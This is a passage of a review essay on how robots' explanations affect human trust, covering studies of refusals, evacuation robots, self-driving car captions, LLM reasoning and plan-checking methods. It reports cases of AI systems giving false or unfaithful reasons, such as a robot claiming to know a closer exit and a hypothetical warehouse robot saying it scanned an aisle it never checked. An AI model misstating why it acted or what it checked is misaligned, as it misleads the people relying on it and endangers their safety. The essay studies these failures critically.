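|---|---|---|
| Last rating before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Rating just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| Final rating | 6.21 | 7.89 |
| Questionnaire before the game | 70.59 | 72.20 |
| Questionnaire after the game | 64.24 | 66.41 |

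Explaining the refusal barely softened the initial drop in trust, but trust recovered almost completely in the group that got the explanation. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to being refused and only later consider whether the refusal was justified. If that's right, a researcher who measured trust only once, straight after the refusal, would have concluded that explaining was useless.

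The questionnaire results support this much less strongly. Scores fell by 6.35 points among players who didn't get the reason and by 5.79 among those who did. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two falls differ by about half a point, which is hardly evidence that the explanation helped. Two items are more encouraging, as ratings of the robot's integrity and of how well it acted as part of the team rose among players who got the reason and fell among the others.

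The two messages also differed in tone. "I'm busy" is curt, and a polite refusal without a reason might have done better. Rescuing someone is also an especially good reason to refuse, and players might not have forgiven the robot so easily if it had said it needed to recharge. Since players couldn't see the rescue, a made-up reason would presumably have worked just as well.

It's also unclear how long such effects last. In Rosenthal and Carter (2020), *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, participants' trust at first differed depending on whether they had received an explanation, but the difference faded as they watched the robot over several trials. The researchers detected these changes with a dual-task design, in which participants supervise the robot while doing something else, but not with a survey. Experiments that rely on a questionnaire after one short session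 could therefore miss an effect, or find one that would soon fade.

### Asking permission and giving reasons

A person may object to what a robot is doing even if they know why it is doing it. In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025) created a conflict over personal space. Twenty participants sat doing dot-to-dot puzzles inside a line of red tape about a metre away, which they were told no robot should cross. Pepper, a 1.2-metre humanoid covertly controlled by an experimenter, then crossed the tape to "scan" the puzzle and stopped about half a metre from the participant.

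Each participant went through four versions of the interaction. The robot either asked "Can I proceed and cross the comfort line?" or crossed without asking, and it either explained that it needed to come closer to collect information or gave no explanation. Trust was clearly higher when the robot asked ($p < 0.001$), but explaining made no detectable difference to trust ($p = 0.491$).

That null result is striking because two of the six answers averaged into the trust score should have favoured the robot that explained itself. They were about whether the participant understood why the robot acted as it did and whether its explanation was helpful. But 20 people are too few to rule out a small benefit, and the robot that asked permission without explaining still told people what it was about to do by asking. One participant said this made him feel more comfortable.

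When the robot crossed the line without asking, it explained why only once it was inside. One participant said the explanation reduced his discomfort but he still wouldn't accept the behaviour. Three others found the robot less polite when it crossed without asking, especially when it then explained itself. These reactions make sense if the participants objected to the robot making the decision itself. Explaining the decision doesn't resolve that objection, and an explanation given afterwards can sound like an excuse.

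The warehouse worker might feel the same if a robot squeezed past her in the aisle and then told her why. But asking permission works only when the person knows enough to answer. She knows how much personal space she wants, but she may not know whether the robot can safely pass a pallet she can't see over.

### More trust without better work

A robot can earn trust by being pleasant and attentive, whether or not the work goes better. In a pilot study, *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), people solved a mystery with Misty, a small social robot that talked with them without a human operator. In the first task, participants asked the robot yes-or-no questions to pick out one of 24 suspects. In the second, they searched technical logs for a missing robot's location and could ask Misty for advice.

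One version of the robot answered questions but otherwise said little. The responsive version offered help when someone seemed stuck, explained its reasoning more often, and expressed sympathy and encouragement. Among the 24 people in the main analysis, average trust on one questionnaire was 67 out of 100 with the responsive robot and 39 with the other. On another questionnaire, the averages were 77 and 59. Task accuracy was 66% with the responsive robot and 60% with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

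This is weak evidence about explanations themselves. The responsive robot expressed reasoning in 37% of exchanges, against 12% for the other robot, but it also gave encouragement in 36%, which the other never did. Either difference could have produced the extra trust. Heron and Lau also left out five sessions in which speech recognition mostly failed. With those included, the estimated effect on each questionnaire fell to about 7 points and could have been zero. They warn that leaving the sessions out may have inflated the effect, because the robot's manner could influence whether a conversation breaks down.

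The extra trust in the responsive robot may have been partly deserved. The researchers classed its guidance as helpful in 84% of exchanges, against 68% for the other robot's, and with only 24 people, a modest gain in accuracy would go unnoticed. But in the second task, neither robot had the answer or could read the logs, so anyone who trusted the responsive one to find the missing robot would have been relying on an ability it didn't have.

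Most of these experiments provide even less evidence about joint work. In Webb and colleagues' experiment, players had to use the robot for some of the fires whether they trusted it or not, and Welzel and colleagues analysed trust but did not score the puzzles. So there is some evidence that a robot's explanations can help trust recover, but very little that they help people and robots get more done.

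### Feeling that one understands

Explanations might improve joint work by giving people a more accurate picture of the robot. Researchers often check this by asking people whether they understand the robot, which is risky. *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) reports on a five-week study of 31 nurses and nursing assistants who worked while a mobile robot patrolled a rehabilitation unit for elderly patients. The robot entered rooms 7,656 times and alerted staff by phone when it found someone on the floor, a patient standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open.

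In the questionnaire, participants answered questions about how the robot worked, each with five possible answers, and said how sure they were of each answer. Their responses gave a score from 0 to 1 for actual understanding and another for felt understanding. The researchers separated topics that participants had had a chance to learn about from those they hadn't. Nineteen people completed the questionnaire just before and just after an introductory tutorial.

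| | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| **Topics the tutorial explained** | | |
| Felt understanding | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Actual understanding | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| **Topics the tutorial left out** | | |
| Felt understanding | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Actual understanding | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The tutorial taught people the material it covered, but it also made them much more confident about material it didn't cover. Their scores on that other material hardly improved and stayed fairly close to the 0.20 expected from guessing.

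Using the robot had a similar effect. People who had spent more hours logged in to the robot's app felt they understood more about topics they had had no chance to learn (a correlation of 0.30), but they actually understood less (−0.40). On topics they could have learned, confidence rose strongly with hours of use, while the rise in actual understanding was too small to distinguish from chance. Confidence also tended to rise over weeks of working near the robot, but these trends weren't statistically significant, so they don't establish that time alone gave people an illusion of understanding.

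The figures for hours of use also need some caution. They come from 67 questionnaires, many of them filled in by the same people at different times, and time logged in to an app is only a rough measure of robot use.

One of the questions shows how misplaced confidence could matter on a ward. The robot classes a door as closed when it can't find a path into the room. A nurse who is confident that it recognises door handles might not expect a badly parked wheelchair to trigger the same alert, and she has no reason to look it up. Gebellí and colleagues put explanations behind an "explain me more" button for active alerts in the app, partly to avoid overwhelming people. But people press such a button when they know that they don't understand something, and the staff who used the robot most were the most confident.

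Gebellí and colleagues didn't measure trust, but they suspect that it may depend on how well people feel they understand the robot, while joint performance depends on how well they actually understand it. If they're right, an explanation could raise trust just by making people feel well informed, without improving joint work on the ward.

### When and how much to explain

Participants in Welzel and colleagues' experiment wanted to hear the robot's reason before it crossed the line. One said that the robot should explain before crossing "or not at all". She thought an advance explanation could raise her trust even if the robot then crossed without permission. This is plausible, because a person who hears the reason early can still move, object or at least avoid being startled. The experiment didn't test this, though, because the robot never crossed without permission after explaining in advance.

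Even a well-timed explanation takes attention away from something else. Nayyar (2020) notes that a robot guiding people out of a building could put them at risk by stopping to explain itself, and that emergency workers are trained to avoid conversation for this reason. When a forklift is coming towards the warehouse worker, she needs to hear "Stop" and can find out why afterwards.

How much explanation people want also depends on what they already know. Two of Welzel and colleagues' participants thought the task was too simple to need explaining. Another liked the explanations but expected them to become repetitive in daily life, and hoped to be able to turn them off. Results from Packy (2025), *The Effect of Explanations from a Robot Teammate on Humans*, suggest that people also need less mental effort to judge explanations once they know the task. The study measured performance and brain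 activity as people judged explanations of varying quality, before and after they had learned a task with a fixed sequence of steps. New workers may therefore need explanations more than experienced workers do, but be less able to judge them.

In industry, people seem to prefer short signals. Pro²Future's *Insights from HRI 2026* (2026) summarises a study by Verena Szojak of people assembling a bicycle with a collaborative robot arm. The participants thought aloud as they worked and gave interviews afterwards. They needed constant feedback about the arm's current state, preferred guidance suited to the situation over complex or generic explanations, and found short text cues and lights easy to use.

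This suits the task, since someone holding a bicycle frame can notice a light without putting the frame down. But the study reports what people wanted, which may not have made them safer or faster. For the warehouse robot, a few words such as "View blocked" would remove most of the ambiguity of a red light and take about a second to read.

### Explanations placed in the scene

A display can also put the explanation on the objects it concerns. *Immersive Explainability* (2025) tested this in virtual reality with a robot that had learned to navigate by trial and error. The display highlighted objects according to how strongly they influenced the robot's decisions. Participants then ranked the objects by their importance to the robot, which tests understanding directly instead of asking people to rate their own. The highlighting significantly improved their rankings, and adding the robot's laser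 measurements made its behaviour seem more predictable. According to *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues, 2026), it didn't significantly raise trust.

Stanescu and colleagues tried something similar in real rooms, using a headset that laid a heatmap over objects to show which parts an object detector was responding to. In one task, the detector had to find a can of beans but also reacted to a can of pet food with a similar label. Sixteen people with experience in AI compared the headset display with flat images that had the same kind of heatmap.

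Thirteen of the participants preferred the display in the room, although it scored about 30% higher on a standard measure of workload. Average trust in the two versions was almost the same, at 3.59 and 3.72, so moving the explanation into the room didn't noticeably change trust. Both versions included explanations, so the comparison doesn't test whether explaining itself affects trust.

Average trust scores could conceal opposite changes in individuals. In the interviews, one participant trusted the detector more because he better understood its limitations, while another trusted it less because the display had helped him discover more problems. Both are reasonable responses to an imperfect detector, but they cancel out in an average. A flat trust score therefore doesn't mean the display failed, particularly if people now know which cans the detector confuses.

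### Should people get reasons or things they can check?

In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue that explainability research has focused on the wrong thing. In their view, people come to understand a system by acting on it and seeing what happens, much as they understand a hammer by using it, so a system is explainable if people can probe it, coordinate with it and correct it. A fluent account of its inner reasoning may not help people do any of these things, and they cite studies in which explanations made people rely more on wrong answers.

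Their main example is a clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. It uses a simple score:

$$s = 1.0\,E + 1.0\,T + 0.5\,A - 1.0\,N$$

Each letter is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if it isn't: the heart tracing is abnormal ($E$), the blood level of troponin, a marker of heart damage, is raised ($T$), the patient is over 65 ($A$), and there is a clear cause unrelated to the heart ($N$). The patient sees the specialist that day if $s$ is at least 2. A 70-year-old with an abnormal tracing scores 1.5 while the blood test is pending, and 2.5 if it shows raised troponin. A nurse can see what changed the decision, and a doctor who disagrees can say which entry is wrong.

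The clinic then tries a chatbot. It gives sensible reasons, but when the doctor asks what would happen if the troponin result alone changed, it answers that this depends on the overall picture. Pafla and colleagues object that the chatbot's reasons don't commit it to a definite change in its answer when a particular fact changes.

They aim this argument at chatbots, but it seems to carry over well to robots. The warehouse robot could project onto the floor an outline of the area it has scanned, instead of telling the worker "I have checked the aisle". She would see the outline stop at the pallet. If she moved the pallet and the outline didn't extend, she would know something was wrong. The safety-rule system by Xu and colleagues allows a similar check in words, because a worker can ask what the robot would do if she stepped back, then step back to find out.

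Edmonds and colleagues found that people trusted a robot more when they saw live displays of its internal decisions than when they read summaries. This suggests that people respond to a robot's inner workings, but it doesn't do much to answer Pafla and colleagues, who ask what helps people check and correct a system. A display can raise trust without helping people do either. The study also compared the displays with summary text, which gave people nothing to act on.

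A better reply is that the clinic's score is the system's inner reasoning, written so that a nurse can use it, rather than an alternative to that reasoning. The nurse can rely on it because changing an entry always changes the decision by the same amount, which holds only because the score alone determines the decision. A cue without such a connection could be as misleading as an unfaithful sentence. For example, if the projector drew its outline from the building plan instead of the scan, the outline would look just as precise, and a worker who never moved the pallet wouldn't find out.

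A person next to a robot also can't safely try some things. A doctor can change an entry in a form and change it back, but the worker shouldn't have to step in front of a moving robot to learn whether it stops for people. Nor can she arrange every combination of dust, darkness and forklifts in which its camera might fail. Engineers have to investigate those cases, and the robot's internal states are useful to them. Pafla and colleagues accept that looking inside a model can help with debugging. The worker could have a cue that she can read at a glance, provided somebody has already checked what produces it.

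## What happens to trust when the explanation is wrong?

People trust a system less when it does the right thing but explains it wrongly. The clearest evidence comes from *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025), a study that kept a self-driving car's driving identical and changed only its explanations. Wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car, less willing to do so, and less confident in its driving.

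The experiment ran online with 232 participants. The researchers used a driving simulator to make videos of 10 to 30 seconds, in which the car dealt with situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or another driver cutting in. The explanation appeared on the dashboard while a synthetic voice read it aloud. Each participant saw nine scenes three times, with a different explanation each time, and rated the car after every video. The researchers made 27 scenes but analyzed only 24 because the car drove imperfectly in the other three.

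| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, as the car brakes for a pedestrian | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Willingness to rely on the car | 3.65 | 2.43 | 1.60 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
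| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All scores run from 0 to 10. Willingness to rely was a choice between relying on the car and taking control, and the researchers rescaled it to match the other scores. People therefore chose to rely on the car about 36% of the time when its explanations were accurate, 24% when it gave a wrong reason, and 16% when it also named the wrong action. These drops are all too large to put down to chance.

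### Is it a mistake to trust the car less?

Confidence in the car's driving was 2.32 points lower with the worst explanations than with accurate ones, a larger drop than for comfort. The car drove equally well in every video, so judged by the videos alone, this is undertrust.

But the participants' reaction may have been sensible. A car that announces a cyclist when a pedestrian is crossing may have misread the scene, and braking happened to be right for both. If so, the same misreading could lead to the wrong action at the next junction. How far a wrong explanation should lower trust depends on whether it is faithful to how the car made its decision. If the driving software did register a cyclist, the passenger has reason to worry about the software. If a separate program wrote the caption, the mistake is only weak evidence about the car's braking. The participants could not tell which kind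 of car they were watching.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that designers could show separate indicators for the explanation system and the driving system, so that a passenger knows the car can still drive when its explanation is wrong. They add that this could mislead people if the two systems are connected. In vision-language-action models that write text before they act, developers often don't know how strongly the text and the actions are connected.

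People also seem to have treated the announcements as information about what the car might do. Wrong announcements that would have caused a crash if the car had acted on them lowered confidence in the driving by 0.45 points more than harmless wrong ones did, and satisfaction with the explanation by 0.46 points more. They also lowered comfort more, by a similar amount, but that difference was not statistically significant.

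### How far the car experiment reaches

The participants had a mean age of 23.6, and nearly three quarters were women. They watched videos at home and stated a preference, but they could not take the wheel and were at no risk of a crash. A real passenger might react more strongly because of the danger, or less strongly because they are distracted by a phone.

The experiment's design also made the errors easy to spot. Someone who sees the same car brake for the same pedestrian three times, with three different explanations, will almost certainly notice that some of them are wrong, whereas passengers normally hear an explanation only once. After the experiment, participants rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important to their decisions than the car's driving ability. But only the explanations varied between versions of a scene, so this ranking may reflect the experiment's design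 more than passengers' priorities.

The study had no version without an explanation, so developers can't tell from its results whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. It also had no version with the wrong action and the right reason, so the extra drop in the last column could come from the kind of error or from hearing two errors instead of one.

The loss of trust didn't spread to self-driving cars in general. Although two thirds of the explanations people heard were wrong, their overall trust in such cars was about the same before and after the experiment. The only significant change was that they felt they understood less well why these cars make their decisions.

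### Errors that people cannot see

Kaufman and colleagues chose driving partly because ordinary people can check an explanation against the road. Their wrong explanations did not match the scene, and anyone watching could see that. An unfaithful explanation, which misstates why the car acted, may contain no visible error. If a car brakes because its map wrongly lists a stop sign, but gives a pedestrian who happens to be crossing as the reason, the passenger sees the pedestrian and is satisfied.

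*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied what happens when people can't check an answer. It used science and maths problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates who knew the basics but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

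The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements that were correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
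| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

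Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments both for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this very well. False trust was highest in the group that got no explanation. Compared with that group, people who read the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones, so the reasoning did help them tell the two apart. They judged as accurately as people who read both sides. People who read the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group that got no explanation.

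The differences on wrong answers are also small and could easily be due to chance. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so people shown the one-sided argument accepted roughly four more of them, and people shown arguments for and against accepted roughly seven fewer. The result is promising for two-sided explanations, but a larger study might not find the same ranking of explanation types.

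People judged answers poorly when they couldn't check them. Even the best groups were wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In every group except the one that saw both sides, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

It is more troubling that participants rated the argument for the answer as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached it. They found it helpful 83.0% of the time, against 56.5% for the model's full reasoning. But a different model wrote that argument after DeepSeek R1 had already answered, so it couldn't describe how DeepSeek R1 reached its answer. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Their opinion of the answer may partly explain their rating of the reasoning, since a person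 who has decided that an answer is wrong is unlikely to praise the reasoning behind it.

Earlier studies that Palod and colleagues cite offer better support for the idea that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI system's output, whether or not it is correct. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found this effect for AI recommendations, and Kim and colleagues (2025) found it for language models' answers to general knowledge questions. In the 2025 study, people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

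### Why the exam results fit robots only in part

The warehouse worker behind the pallet has to decide whether to accept the robot's statement that "the aisle is clear", but she can't see enough to check it. She is like someone who is given an answer to an exam problem she can't solve. An explanation such as "I scanned the whole aisle" could persuade her, as an explanation of the answer could persuade the person taking the exam.

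She also has only a few seconds, while participants in the exam study spent about 20 minutes on eight problems. She can listen for an engine or lean round the pallet, and over the weeks she sees whether the robot's messages turn out to be right. She may be more careful because a mistake could make her lose a leg rather than 25 cents.

The false-trust percentages don't carry over either, because they depend on how often the system is right. Palod and colleagues made the AI wrong half the time. Suppose that a robot is right 95% of the time, and that the worker accepts 75% of its right messages and 54% of its wrong ones, like the people who saw the full reasoning. Her false trust would be

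$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.54}{0.05 \times 0.54 + 0.95 \times 0.75} \approx 3.7\%$$

instead of 41.9%. She would look well calibrated by this measure, although she would still step into the aisle on more than half of the occasions when the robot was wrong.

A two-sided explanation might suit a robot better than it suits an exam answer. The robot could say, "I see no forklift in the near half. A pallet hides the far half." The second sentence gives the argument against entering, which is the missing evidence, and the whole explanation takes about three seconds to hear. But this works only if the robot's software tracks what the robot hasn't seen, because a language model told to give a counter-argument could invent one.

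### Following a robot out of a building

People can overtrust a robot even after watching it fail. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which a robot guided people in an ordinary task before the building filled with artificial smoke and the fire alarm went off. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it navigate badly minutes before. In a follow-up test, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people didn't leave by the safe way they had come in. R&D World reported in 2016 that, of 42 people in the research, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three used the marked emergency exit.

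These experiments are about directions and didn't compare different explanations. They also don't establish what people were trusting. Wagner, one of the 2016 researchers, acknowledges in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) how hard it is to stage a convincing emergency for people who know they are in an experiment. A participant who assumed the university wouldn't lead her into a real fire might have followed the robot even if she had little confidence in its abilities.

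Later tests in simulation found much less obedience. Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, compared people's willingness to follow a robot with their willingness to follow a crowd. Wagner's review gives the results for a virtual robot that offered to lead people all the way to an exit:

| | No crowd | A crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| The robot had made no mistakes | 75% followed | 45% followed |
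| The robot had made a mistake | 60% followed | under 12% followed |

When several robots stood at junctions and pointed the way, at most 27% of people followed their directions, and almost nobody did if there was a crowd. People in these simulations responded to the robot's earlier mistakes, but they responded more to other people.

This isn't a straightforward failure to replicate the 2016 result, because a person at a computer can't smell smoke and the original participants had no crowd to follow. Wagner reports "mixed results" from his laboratory's physical experiments to check its simulations. He also cites a physical test by Boukas and colleagues (2015) in which about 12% of evacuees followed a robot. The finding that everybody follows a faulty robot therefore seems to depend heavily on the setting.

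### A reason that nobody could check

One of these simulations comes close to testing a misleading explanation from a robot. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), a virtual robot led participants to a meeting room by a roundabout route that included a figure of eight around office cubicles. When an emergency then began, a crowd ran left and the robot offered to lead participants to the right. About 60 people saw each version of the robot's message.

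| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (from the earlier experiment) | 12% |
| A polite request to follow | 22% |
| The request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Nayyar and colleagues expected even an empty reason to persuade people to follow the robot, because a 1978 psychology experiment found that people often comply when a request merely sounds as though it contains a reason. But "Because I am a robot" had no detectable effect. Claiming to know the closest exit doubled the number of followers compared with the bare request, a statistically significant difference. So people paid attention to what the robot told them, even though they couldn't verify it.

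People were also misled, at least slightly, because the two exits were equally far away and the robot had no closer one to offer. Its recent behaviour had given them little reason to believe it knew the building, and 64% of people in pilot tests had rated its guidance as bad. This is the best evidence so far that an explanation can restore reliance on a robot that has just performed poorly.

The study does not show that a false explanation leads people into danger. Participants lost nothing by following the robot, because its exit was as good as the crowd's. The physical set-up in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) would make a stricter test, because its robot directs people towards an unfamiliar exit that is further away. The test would also need messages that give a true reason, for comparison with the false one.

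### Does a body add authority?

Wagner recommends that evacuation robots act as authority figures, since people in emergencies are often slow to leave. He also wants developers to show that such a robot will do no harm before anyone deploys it. But authority makes people comply with bad directions as well as good ones. Wagner mentions that during the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, loudspeaker announcements told people who were evacuating to return to their desks. Listeners in the building could hardly check that advice. Similarly, a robot with an out-of-date map could send people to an exit that no longer exists.

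It is less clear whether a body itself adds to this authority. In *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) interviewed 17 people who already had close relationships with AI companions, mostly friendships but some romantic. Participants kept a photo diary for three weeks, imagining their companion in the room with them, visible through mixed-reality glasses. The researchers then made pictures of these scenes and discussed them with each participant. They conclude that a visible body could give the companion what they call spatial authority, and so increase the risk that someone follows bad advice about where to go or what to do.

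This suggests a mechanism, but it's weak evidence about robots. The bodies were imaginary and virtual, and the participants were unusually attached to their companions. Nobody in the study followed a wrong direction. A warehouse worker is unlikely to feel much affection for a machine that carries boxes, though she might still be influenced by a robot that blocks her path and gestures towards an aisle.

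The comparisons that Wagner reviews don't settle whether a robot's body makes people more likely to act on its advice. His group showed people the same guidance gestures from a simulated robot, a robot on video and a robot in the room, and found little difference. But the experiment measured whether people understood the directions, not whether they followed them. To isolate the effect of a body, researchers would need to give the same wrong advice through a loudspeaker and through a robot, and count how many people act on it in each case.

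### Which effects have researchers shown for robots?

Taken together, these studies suggest a hypothesis. Explanation errors that people notice lower their trust in a sound system, and errors that they don't notice raise their trust in an unsound one. Applied to the warehouse robot, the combinations look like this:

| | The worker notices the error | The worker doesn't notice the error |
|---|---|---|
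| **The robot checks the aisle properly** | It calls a parked trolley a forklift. She doubts it and wastes time checking for herself. | It gives a tidy reason that isn't the real one. She comes to no harm for now. |
| **The robot doesn't check the aisle** | It describes racks that aren't there. She stops relying on it, as she should. | It tells her that it has scanned the whole aisle. She steps in. |

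Kaufman and colleagues have shown the effect in the top left cell for an embodied system, but the system was simulated and they measured stated preferences rather than behaviour. No study described here has properly shown the effect in the bottom right cell for robots. The evidence for that effect comes mainly from people reading text on screens. The evacuation simulation is consistent with it, but the false reason used there was harmless. The 2016 experiment showed overtrust but didn't test explanations.

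A direct test would need to vary whether the robot works properly, whether its explanation is true, and whether people can see enough to notice a false explanation. It would also need a group that gets no explanation. Researchers could run it safely in virtual reality, with a pallet that blocks the participant's view in only some trials, and count how often people step in front of a forklift. Studies that average over visible and hidden errors could easily miss both effects, which may be one reason the overall link between explainability and trust is so weak.

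If the hypothesis is right, ordinary product development could make robots more dangerous, because users complain about the errors they notice and developers fix what users complain about. Kaufman and colleagues advise developers who can improve only one thing to start by describing the car's actions correctly. Their results don't clearly support that priority, because a wrong reason alone caused more than half of the total drop on every measure. Passengers can also check those descriptions themselves, so a developer who fixed only the descriptions would leave uncorrected the reasons that nobody in the car can check.

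Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They argue that the field should stop trying to win users' trust with explanations that a second, simpler model produces after the fact, and should have qualified experts test the system's outputs instead. This is appealing for the hidden errors, because the worker can't catch them however carefully she listens. But it would not help her much when she has to decide whether a particular message about an aisle is wrong.

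Removing visible flaws from explanations can also take away a useful warning. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, inconsistencies in an explanation made people less likely to rely on a wrong answer. Developers who train a robot to give more consistent explanations, as Foutter and colleagues did with their driving model, also need to make sure that its perception improves. Otherwise the robot will misread the aisle as often as before, but the worker will no longer hear the inconsistencies that could reveal the mistake.

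## How can a robot's evidence be checked before and after it acts?

When a pallet blocks a worker's view of an aisle, she can't check what a robot reports about it. Software can check some of the robot's evidence before the robot acts, and an engineer can check more afterwards if the robot kept the right records. Checks before the action have to be quick, so they usually compare information the robot already has, such as its plan and its next movement. A later review can take weeks, but it comes too late to help anyone the robot has already misled.

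### Comparing the action with the plan

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, studied robot arms that write a sensible plan and then do something else. In their example, the arm plans to pick up a tin of soup but grasps the cream cheese. Their method, SEAL, works with a VLA that alternates between writing a plan and moving. After each new plan, it goes through three steps:

1. The VLA proposes ten different series of movements for the next part of the plan. Each series continues until the VLA is ready to write again.
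2. A simulator predicts how the scene would look after each series.
3. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, receives the plan, an image from the start of the task and images of the predicted result. It answers whether the result fulfils the plan, and the robot carries out the first series that passes.

The table shows how often the arm succeeded in simulation after training on the largest dataset, with 50 attempts per task.

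| Type of task | Without SEAL | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar tasks | 38% | 53% |

SEAL can only choose among movements that the VLA proposes. After training on the smallest dataset, the arm completed 18% of the new combinations without SEAL and 16% with it, probably because few of the proposals would have worked.

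The simulated tests also made prediction unusually easy, because copies of the arm's own simulator predicted the results with essentially no error. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and either could fail to predict that a box will slip.

The average computing time per step rose from 147 milliseconds with one proposal to 347 with ten. Each query to GPT-4o takes much longer, 7 to 10 seconds, but the queries run in the background and each one covers many small movements. This delay is acceptable in a simulated kitchen, but a forklift moving at two metres per second would travel 14 to 20 metres during a single query.

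SEAL doesn't check whether the plan makes sense. If the warehouse robot wrote "The aisle is clear, drive in" without looking, SEAL would help it carry out that plan more reliably. This matters less in the familiar tasks Wu and colleagues tested, where the written plans were correct and most failures came from the movements. GPT-4o is also given only the start and predicted end of each movement, so it could approve one that puts the soup in the basket but hits somebody's hand on the way. It sometimes misjudges whether the gripper is touching an object, and it makes more mistakes when one object hides another.

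### Comparing the reasoning with the image

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, instead check a model's written reasoning against the image. Although they use the term "perceptual faithfulness", they are testing whether the reasoning is grounded. A language model first lists the objects mentioned in a reasoning step. For each object, one vision model then estimates the probability $c_p$ that it appears anywhere in the image, and another tries to locate it and gives a confidence $c_g$. The software combines the two:

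$$c = 0.7\,c_p + 0.3\,c_g$$

An object scores 1 if $c$ is above 0.6, 0 if $c$ is below 0.4, and $c$ otherwise. The score for the step is the average over its objects. If this average falls below a set minimum, the model has to rewrite the step using what the vision models found.

Suppose the warehouse robot writes, "There is a pallet at the entrance and a forklift behind it." If the pallet gets $c_p = 0.9$ and $c_g = 0.7$, its combined value is 0.84 and it scores 1. If the forklift gets 0.3 and 0.2, its combined value is 0.27 and it scores 0. The whole step then scores 0.5, so if the minimum is 0.6, the robot would have to rewrite it.

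In tests on still images, the method raised the average scores of three models from 46–48 out of 100 to 52–59. The paper's headline improvement of up to 24% comes from a comparison with a prompting method that had made one model perform much worse than it did with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. That model gained about 10 points over ordinary reasoning. The method's scores may also be inflated, because the same kinds of vision models guided the rewriting and marked the result. Li and colleagues had people check whether the software listed the right objects, but did not have them check on a large scale whether the reasoning was better grounded.

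The models' final answers were about as accurate as before. On one set of everyday photographs, the extra checking raised the average time per answer from 4.65 to 14.04 seconds.

The method checks only whether objects exist, so it could accept "a parked forklift" when the forklift is moving. It also fits poorly with "the aisle is clear", the message the worker most needs to be true, because that message claims something is absent, while under the published method a step scores higher for naming things that are present. To support a claim of absence, a robot has to show that it looked everywhere a forklift could be.

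Neither method would detect that an image is out of date. An image of an empty aisle still supports the sentence "the aisle is empty" 40 seconds later, even though a forklift may have driven in since.

### What should a robot record?

A useful audit record lets someone who wasn't there work out what the robot did and whether it had good grounds for doing it. This invented entry records a message the warehouse robot gave to the worker.

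| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | "The aisle is clear, you can step in." |
| Time of output | 03:27:50 |
| Alternative considered | "Please wait." |
| Reason | No person or vehicle detected between the racks |
| Observation relied on | Front camera, image 90417, whole of aisle 7 in view |
| Camera took the image at | 03:27:10 |
| Image reached the planner at | 03:27:49 |
| Age of image at output | 40 seconds |
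| Software | Perception 4.2.1, planner 3.8.0 |
| Checks | Message matches image: passed. Image under 2 seconds old: passed. |
| Human interventions | None |

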